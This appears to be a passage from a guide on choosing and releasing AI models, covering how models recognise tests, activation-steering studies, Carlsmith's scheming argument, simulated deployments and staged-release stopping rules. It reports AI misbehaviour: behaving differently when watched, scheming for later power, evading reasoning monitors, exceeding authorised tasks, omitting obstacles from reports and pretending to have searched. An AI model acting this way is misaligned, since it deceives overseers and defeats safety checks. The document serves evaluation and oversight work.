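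A tester can fairly easily measure whether a model recognises a test, by asking it, and how often it mentions testing, by searching transcripts. To measure whether recognition changes the model's behaviour, the tester has to compare what the model does when it recognises a test with what it does in the same situation when it believes the situation is real. It is hard to create a test that the model believes is real.

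*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models distinguish tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, such as public chat logs and user-shared coding sessions. They showed twelve models each transcript followed by a question, such as whether the conversation came from a benchmark or from ordinary use. For each model, they used a fifth of the transcripts to choose, from a list of 20 questions, the set of up to five that worked best. A transcript's score was the share of those questions on which the model called it a test.

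The researchers then calculated how often a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. It ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had a higher AUROC than that company's older ones.

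These scores are probably somewhat too high as a measure of how well the models recognise tests. They cover all the transcripts, including the fifth that the researchers used to choose the questions. The test transcripts were also mostly chats, many of them short questions and answers, while coding sessions made up much of the real use. A model could therefore do fairly well just by telling short question-and-answer chats from coding sessions.

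The answers also depend on which model wrote the transcript and how the question is worded. When six models judged one another's transcripts of real use, every judge rated those of Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. On a scale where 1 means certainly a test, Claude Opus transcripts averaged 0.41, GPT transcripts 0.53 and Gemini transcripts 0.60. A buyer who compared vendors on this measure could mistake a difference in writing style for a difference in awareness. Wording had an even larger effect on GPT-5.4. On two sets of work-like tasks, it called the transcripts tests at least 89% of the time when asked about origin but almost never when asked about motivation, apparently because it counted benchmark tasks as useful work too.

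Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on how often models recognise a test unprompted, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so without being asked. This assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

### The UK case study

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied both whether models recognise a test and whether they mention it (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The researchers gave GPT-5 and three Claude models (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5) the role of research assistant inside an AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. To make the setting realistic, they imitated the tools and system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. A program built on Petri simulated the users and the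 computer's replies.

A model might recognise such a test by its setting or by its task. To separate these two cues, the researchers compared transcripts from three sources: their staff's real use of Claude Code, the same tasks rerun in the simulation, and the sabotage scenarios.

The simulation was convincing on ordinary tasks. When given one real and one simulated transcript, most of the Claude models identified the simulated one less often than chance, and the best, the Opus 4.5 snapshot, was right 62% of the time. (GPT-5 was not included in this comparison.) But all the Claude models could distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real use, often because the scenarios were more sensitive and the stakes higher.

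Souly and colleagues argue that recognising a test by its task matters less if the same task also occurs in real use, because the model would be just as suspicious there. This is reasonable for work that models already do, but less reassuring for tasks that nobody has given them outside a test, which include many of the most dangerous ones.

Across all scenarios, the Opus 4.5 snapshot mentioned the possibility of a test about half as often as Sonnet 4.5 did (12.7% of cases versus 26.5% without extended reasoning, and 17.1% versus 36.3% with it). Yet when asked directly, the snapshot recognised tests as well as Sonnet 4.5, or two to three percentage points better. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not see its reasoning.

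Mentioning tests is a poor reason to reject a candidate. Doing so would select for models that don't mention tests, and a model can stop mentioning them without losing any ability to recognise them. The rate of mentions also depends on the checkpoint. Li and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic, the rate in Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

When models raised the possibility of a test, they often did the task anyway and later reasoned as if the situation were real. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but all those that staff checked were false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that a model that sabotages only when it is confident it won't be caught could have produced the same results.

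### Signals inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity don't have to rely on what it says. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six openly available models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. The two prompts in each pair differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluation. Each layer of a model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, its *activations*. For each layer, the researchers averaged the difference between the two members of a pair:

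*v* = average of (*a*(real) − *a*(test)),

where *a* is the list of activations at the end of the prompt. The result is a direction, and a new prompt gets a score according to how far its own activations point that way:

score = *a*(prompt) · *v* / |*v*|.

A low score means that the model's internal state resembles its state in a test. Heidari and colleagues tested the score on 100 real chat prompts and 100 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. It separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. Choosing the best of dozens of layers inflates that result, and at some layers the score did worse than guessing. However, they report that random directions did not separate the prompts in the same way.

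The models rarely said they were being tested, although this signal suggested they could tell. Each model wrote 3,000 replies to MASK prompts, and GPT-5.4 graded them for signs that the model thought it was in a test. At least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no such signs. The internal score also hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no stronger than with a random direction.

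The researchers then pushed the activations towards the test side while the model was writing, a technique called *steering*. On a scale from 0 to 3, this raised the average grade for mentions by up to 0.2 points in the larger Olmo 3 model, 0.7 in the smaller one and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. The signal can therefore influence what a model writes, even though it poorly predicts what the model writes without steering. In Qwen3-32B, the effect was irregular and many replies were empty.

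None of this measures whether the models behaved better. Heidari and colleagues used the prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, but did not score the replies for honesty.

In their results for Olmo 3, the signal was already present after pre-training. Supervised fine-tuning changed its direction, but later stages left it almost unchanged. In the larger model, the share of replies with some sign of awareness rose from 0.9% after pre-training to 3.4% after fine-tuning and 6.1% at the end of training. Because the signal changed so little after fine-tuning, late checkpoints of one run may recognise tests about equally well. That would leave a developer little variation to select on, though the checkpoints could still differ in how they act on that recognition.

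### Evidence that recognition changes behaviour

The most direct evidence comes from steering experiments. Li and colleagues cite work by three groups, including Anthropic, in which strengthening or removing a model's internal representation of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour. Recognising a test can therefore change how at least some models behave. The size of the effect is harder to judge because steering can also disrupt a model in other ways, as it did when Qwen3-32B gave empty replies.

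Research published in 2026 is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Heidari and colleagues cite both *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*. Both could be right, for different models and tests.

Thinking about the grader doesn't necessarily improve a model's score. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Beam, an open-weight model, had to design DNA fragments. Beam searched its test environment for files whose names suggested graders or expected answers, but found nothing useful and solved 82.1% of the tasks it completed. GLM-5.2 hardly mentioned grading, never searched for such files, and solved all of them.

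### An evaluator that gave no assessment

Heidari and colleagues report that a third-party evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. They cite page 118 of an Anthropic system card, apparently the one for Claude Opus 4.6. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, names the evaluator as Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception.

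The Opus 4.6 card lists evaluation awareness among the subjects of Anthropic's alignment assessment. According to a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic's measure of how often the model mentions being tested had improved since Opus 4.5, but other analysis, inside and outside the company, suggested that Opus 4.6 could often recognise tests without saying so. If the outside evaluator saw frequent mentions while Anthropic's measure improved, the rate of mentions must depend heavily on the test, so a single figure for a model means little.

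The evaluator's decision meant that one expected piece of evidence was missing. It is not evidence that Opus 4.6 was misaligned or that it behaved differently in tests. A developer's decision rule should also cover missing assessments. If the developer counts only the assessments that evaluators complete, a model that is good at spotting tests could collect fewer bad reports for that reason alone.

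Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 claims that the company's alignment assessment carried little risk from contamination or Goodhart's law. In his review, thezvi agreed that awareness of being tested was not yet distorting the results much, but predicted that later models would recognise tests more often and say so less. In the system card summary for a later model, Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports improvement over Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures, along with "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". This progress is hard to interpret because better behaviour and better recognition of tests would both raise the scores.

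### Carlsmith's argument about motives

The test-dependent behaviour described so far can be explained by habits learned in training. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines a more worrying possibility, which he calls *scheming*, where a model performs well in training to gain power later. A scheming model must understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the current task, and expect that performing well now will give it or other AI systems more power later.

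Good performance is compatible with many motives. Suppose a developer rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model without a hidden plan must want something close to that, such as gold coins, round gold objects or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all of future time, and would still collect the coins to keep the developer's approval until it can pursue its real goal. In this sense, many more scheming goals than honest ones fit the same training record. Passing an alignment test doesn't rule out scheming either, because a schemer would try to pass.

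Carlsmith doesn't think counting goals is enough, because training may be more likely to produce some kinds of goals than others. Similarly, Bob may eat Mexican food because he prefers it, even if his town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith instead relies on a looser version of the argument, that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason why training wouldn't produce one.

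He gives several such reasons:

- Scheming may not work. Training keeps adjusting a model even while it performs well, so the goal it is trying to protect may change anyway. A real chance of gaining power may also never come, or may come too late.
- Scheming takes extra reasoning. The model has to work out why good performance serves its hidden goal and keep checking for a chance to act. This may hurt its performance, and developers can raise the cost by putting models under time pressure or making real opportunities hard to distinguish from traps.
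- Before a model understands that it is in training, it cannot hide a long-term goal strategically. Training then penalises the goal whenever it leads to a loss of reward.

Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that a model would be a schemer if it was goal-directed, understood its situation, was somewhat more capable than humans and was trained with the standard methods of the time. He calls this a gut estimate. It is not an estimate of the share of schemers among the candidates that developers compare today.

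If honest models and schemers both pass a test, testing more candidates cannot separate them, and the proportion of schemers among those that pass depends almost entirely on what training produced. The extra reasoning that scheming requires may make a model slightly worse at its work. If so, ranking candidates by ability favours honest models, though the effect may be far too small to matter among a handful of candidates.

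### What nobody has shown

No public study has shown that choosing among real candidates has raised the share of test-dependent models. The example with 1,000 candidates shows only how this could happen, and the experiments show only that many models can recognise tests.

The rise in test recognition from older to newer models is weak evidence that competitive testing selects for it. A model that understands conversations better should also get better at recognising tests, even if nobody selects for that. The published studies also mostly test released models, so they provide little evidence of how those models differ from the candidates developers rejected.

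A direct study would compare each candidate's behaviour in recognisable tests with its behaviour in use, for both accepted and rejected candidates. If the effect were as large as in the example, dozens of each would probably be enough to detect it. But only developers have the rejected candidates, and they would have to let those models do realistic work. Nobody knows how common test-dependent candidates are before selection, so the 13% in the example is not an estimate for any real developer.

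### What testers can do

The most obvious response is to make tests more realistic. The UK simulation did this for ordinary coding work, and Sonnet 4.5 judged it less test-like than the original Petri 74% of the time. But making the setting more realistic does not make a rare and suspicious task look common.

Automated testing can also hide a model's suspicion that it is being tested. If the model becomes suspicious, Petri can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again. Souly and colleagues point out that it may then find an attempt in which the model is still suspicious but doesn't show it. They expect this effect to be small with current models, but it is another case of the winner's curse, because the program keeps the attempt that looks most natural.

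Testers can also compare how often a model mentions testing during tests and in real traffic. Reflection used prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, to stand in for traffic. Beam mentioned testing about as often in most of Reflection's safety tests as it did on these prompts. The exception was the jailbreak tests, where Beam sometimes said the user was attempting a jailbreak. A large difference would show that a test looks artificial, but a small one is less informative because, as Reflection notes, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. WildChat users may also want different things than Beam's customers do.

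For its alignment audits, Reflection discarded the runs in which a judge model classified Beam as having recognised the test. This removes results that are probably misleading, but it keeps every run in which Beam recognised the test without saying so. If mentioning a test and recognising it are as loosely connected as Heidari and colleagues found, such a filter will miss many runs in which the model recognised the test.

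A developer can also use steering to suppress the candidate's internal signal that it is being tested, then run the alignment test again and see whether the candidate behaves worse. A large drop in the score would be a good reason to distrust the original result. If nothing changes, the candidate may be sound, or the developer may have suppressed the wrong signal. A buyer of a closed model cannot run this check because it requires access to the model's internal activity.

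Testers can also avoid simulation. Reflection has Beam running a vending business in its New York office, where Beam finds suppliers and sets prices. Its spending is capped, and humans must approve bank transfers. The customers are real employees, so Beam has less reason to think its actions have no consequences. But one long trial cannot compare eight candidates under the same conditions. Developers can also replay past conversations with a new candidate, which keeps the tasks realistic and allows a fair comparison.

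A simpler option during a pilot is for the insurer to mix its test questions with policyholders' real ones, using the same system prompt, format and tools, so that little apart from the content could identify a test. This would reveal a candidate that is careful about privacy only when a question looks like a privacy test. It would not show what the candidate would do if it could approve its own claims payments, because ordinary policyholders' questions never give it that chance.

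## Rehearsing deployment, releasing in stages and rejecting every candidate

A developer that replays old conversations with a new candidate can also forecast how often the candidate will misbehave in use, then check the forecast after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with GPT-5 series models and published the results in July 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

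### How a simulated deployment works

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the model now in use, after removing details that identify the users. Keep each conversation up to the sampled message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate write the next reply.
3. Search the replies with an automated auditor for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any to the list.
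4. Fix the grading instructions and have a judge model check each reply for every fault on the list. The share of replies with a fault is the forecast for that fault.
5. If the company releases the candidate, grade its real conversations in the same way and compare.

The list for GPT-5.4 had 20 faults, including harassment and inventing web search results. The candidate writes only one reply in each conversation, and everything before it comes from the user and the old model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

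All candidates can answer the same messages, so the method suits a choice between them. The winner's curse still applies. Suppose each of eight candidates has a fault in 10 of every 100,000 replies and writes 200,000 replies. Each should produce about 20 faulty replies, give or take 4.5. If their errors are independent, the lowest forecast will be about 7 per 100,000, so a developer who picks that candidate should expect a higher rate after release than the forecast.

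### Forecasts and outcomes

For GPT-5.4, the researchers reused conversations with GPT-5.2 and compared the forecasts with two weeks of real use in March 2026. The table shows rates for six of the 20 faults, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
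| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast is impressive because the rate tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The last forecast, for *calculator hacking*, was badly wrong. Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a steep fall, but the rate tripled and ended up 21 times higher than the forecast.

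Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some faults are a hundred times more common than others, so even forecasting no change would probably produce a high correlation.

Williams and colleagues tested that simpler forecast, which uses the old model's rates for the new model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better than the simpler forecast on 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer on 8 of the 11 faults whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but on only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change that much, so it can't use the simulation for those faults and the old rates for the rest.

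The simulation was better at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common, which is encouraging for anyone choosing between candidates. Where a rate changed by at least 1.5 times, it got the direction right 84% of the time. OpenAI also tests some faults with difficult prompts, chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. For those faults, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by that much, while the difficult prompts got it right in 7.

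The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release, but before looking at the outcomes. The table shows this second set, so its forecasts were not strictly made in advance.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulation's technical environment. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations, some rates still differed greatly from those in actual use. Without this mismatch, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers say they have since fixed what they think was the main cause, a difference in the software that generates the replies.

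### Whether the model notices

Reused conversations look much less like tests than invented ones. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the model's transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of its real conversations. The researchers also measured how often the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test and how often it considered how its work might be checked. In the simulation, these two rates and the classification rate were all within 2.6 times their levels in real use.

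In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun. A new candidate has to continue another model's conversation, and it might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they change files and contact other systems. A developer can't let an untested candidate do this on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, a collection of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model shown a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 11.6% without these aids. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses deployment simulation to forecast misbehaviour in the company's internal coding work.

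A buyer can test candidates on its own records. The insurer could give each candidate last year's questions from policyholders, although it would need permission and a way to remove personal details. Outside researchers can use public conversations instead, but their forecasts are less accurate. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent OpenAI data.

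### What past traffic cannot cover

Old conversations show what people asked the old model. If the new model can approve insurance claims, people will ask it to, but last year's records contain no such requests. A single reply also can't show whether someone becomes dependent on the chatbot over several months.

OpenAI's sample also excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from companies that build on its models, so a bank that buys access for its own software can't assume the forecasts apply to it.

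Simulations can also miss rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a million simulated ones, so developers still need tests that deliberately provoke such faults.

### Releasing in stages

In a *staged release*, a company gives the new model to a small share of users, checks the results and then increases the share. This limits how many people a fault can harm before someone notices it, but a small stage reveals only common faults.

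If a fault occurs independently with probability *p* in each interaction, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* interactions is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), which is about 3/*p* when *p* is small. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 interactions therefore requires about 30,000 interactions. Conversely, a company that sees no such fault in 30,000 interactions can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

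Suppose the insurer receives 2,000 questions a day.

| Stage | Share of questions | Length | Total answers so far | Rarest fault with a 95% chance of having appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2 weeks | 1,400 | 1 in 470 |
| 2 | 25% | 2 weeks | 8,400 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 3 | 50% | 4 weeks | 36,400 | 1 in 12,000 |

These figures hold only if someone recognises the fault whenever it occurs. The insurer needs twice as many answers if its checks catch only half the cases. It also needs more if a few customers ask most of the questions.

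Stages can also differ in what the model is allowed to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, with a safety review between them. In the research stage, the model works in isolated systems without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out of those systems. Employees then use the model for practical work, and finally the company releases it to customers. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also required an alignment test that could block the model from internal use. Such a test matters for agents because they can do damage inside the company before release.

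### Stopping rules and the way back

The company should write down in advance what will stop the release. Some faults, such as showing one customer's medical records to another, justify stopping at the first case. For less serious faults, a limit on the number of cases works well.

Suppose the insurer can tolerate one seriously wrong statement about cover in every 30,000 answers, and decides to stop the release if it finds a fourth within the first 30,000. This rule has about a 2% chance of stopping a model that meets the standard, and a 73% chance of stopping one that makes such errors five times as often. If that isn't good enough, the insurer can stop at the third case and accept more false alarms.

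The insurer can check such a count every day without raising the number of false alarms, because a count never goes down. But if a team checks a p-value five times during a trial and stops the first time it falls below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%.

A stopping rule is useful only if the company can return to the old model. OpenAI needed about a day to restore an earlier GPT-4o, even though it was restoring its own model on its own computers. A buyer's vendor may have withdrawn the old model, or the new one may have saved customer records in a form the old one can't read. The insurer should keep its contract for the incumbent until the last stage is over, and practise switching back with real traffic before the first stage begins. It should also record which model answered each customer, because switching back doesn't correct wrong advice that customers have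 already received.

### Rejecting every candidate

The adoption threshold and the gates can rule out all eight candidates that a team has tested. The team should treat that as an ordinary result, even though it will feel that it has to choose one. If each candidate had a 30% chance of being acceptable, all eight would fail only 6% of the time if those chances were independent, but 70% of the time if the candidates came from one training run and were acceptable or unacceptable together.

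In September 2026, for example, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after running internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond its authorised tasks without asking, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

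Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this gain in persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A weighted average of persistence and staying within scope might have favoured the new model, but OpenAI treated staying within scope more like a pass-or-fail requirement.

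The incumbent had also set a high standard. OpenAI reported that, in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. But Mint notes that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation.

### What has happened since

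On 26 October, OpenAI published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after dropping GPT-6.1 Astra. The next day, OpenAI said it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example.

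The new model may still have some of the old one's faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users, which resembles one of the reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, and in some tests it was better at evading the software that monitors its reasoning. Thezvi expects the tests to become more misleading over time, so he argues that equal scores are a step backward.

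The September press reports gave neither GPT-6.1 Astra's scores nor a pass mark, so readers can't tell how far the model fell short. It is also unclear whether OpenAI started again. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company planned to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning for later versions. If GPT-6.2 Astra came from that work, OpenAI repaired a failing candidate, and the newer model's better results are weaker evidence than a pass by a separately trained model would be.

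### The pressure to release something

OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra on the day Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the day before OpenAI's own developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome. So a developer can reject a candidate despite considerable commercial pressure to release it.

But OpenAI's circumstances made the decision easier, and a company in a different position might have decided differently. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, so OpenAI still had a strong product to sell. It also faced pressure not to release a new one. During a test that summer, hundreds of its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Asianet Newsable reports that a Senate hearing on rogue agents was due that week, and that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks.

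Competition can also lead developers to change their own safety rules. Many developers have published safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the elements they share. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* likewise describes setting risk thresholds in advance and being prepared to pause if the safeguards for a threshold are not in place. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

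A serious argument for such a condition is that if one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the most advanced model may come from a less careful company. But the condition makes the rule depend on something other than the model. The same model with the same faults could lead to a pause one year and not the next, because a rival has caught up. The condition is also most likely to remove the pause when competition is fiercest and a company has the strongest reasons to hurry. Anthropic's rule concerned dangerous development in general, not the everyday choice between checkpoints, but the same reasoning can weaken any release gate.

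Money already spent is a poor reason to release a model, because training costs the same whether or not the company releases it. It is more useful to compare what the company would gain from releasing the candidate now with what it would gain from keeping the incumbent while it trains another. A fixed launch date distorts this comparison by making any delay look like a failure. A company can reduce this distortion by announcing a date only after a candidate has passed, or by planning an event that works without a new model.

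Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most dangerous abilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Because the people who answer for revenue can overrule the safety advisers, the board committee needs to see the advisers' original recommendation as well as the final decision.

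### A decision record

A written record lets someone who wasn't involved in the choice check it later. The team should start the record before testing and add every run, including informal ones, because people tend to forget the runs that led nowhere. This invented example continues the insurer's choice between A and B. Its corrected scores account for the errors that the candidates share because they answered the same questions.

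| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Adopt B in three stages, starting with 5% of questions. |
| Rule set before testing | Keep the incumbent unless a candidate passes every gate and leads it by at least 2 points. If the leaders can't be separated, choose the cheaper one. |
| Candidates tried | Eight, from five vendors. Three failed the privacy gate. |
| Tests consulted, and how often | Selection set of 500 questions: twice, the second time after a change to the system prompt. Privacy gate: once per candidate, and again on the version of B that will ship. Held-out set of 500 questions: once, for B only. |
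| Scores | Average of the eight: 70.0%. Incumbent: 69.4%. A: 74.0% measured, 72.9% corrected. B: 73.2% measured, 72.3% corrected, 71.8% on the held-out set (standard error 2 points). |
| Reason for choosing B | The test can't separate A from B, and B costs half as much to run. |
| First objection | A claims handler found B too reassuring about flood damage. Answer: on 150 more flood questions, B misstated the cover twice and the incumbent five times. The handler withdrew the objection. |
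| Second objection | The data protection officer wanted a longer privacy test. The head of claims overruled this because stage 1 has extra privacy checks. The officer still disagrees. |
| Conditions for withdrawal | Return to the incumbent after any disclosure of one customer's data to another, or after the fourth serious misstatement of cover in the first 30,000 answers. |
| Way back | The duty manager can order the switch at any hour. It took 12 minutes in the last rehearsal. The incumbent's contract runs until three months after stage 3. |
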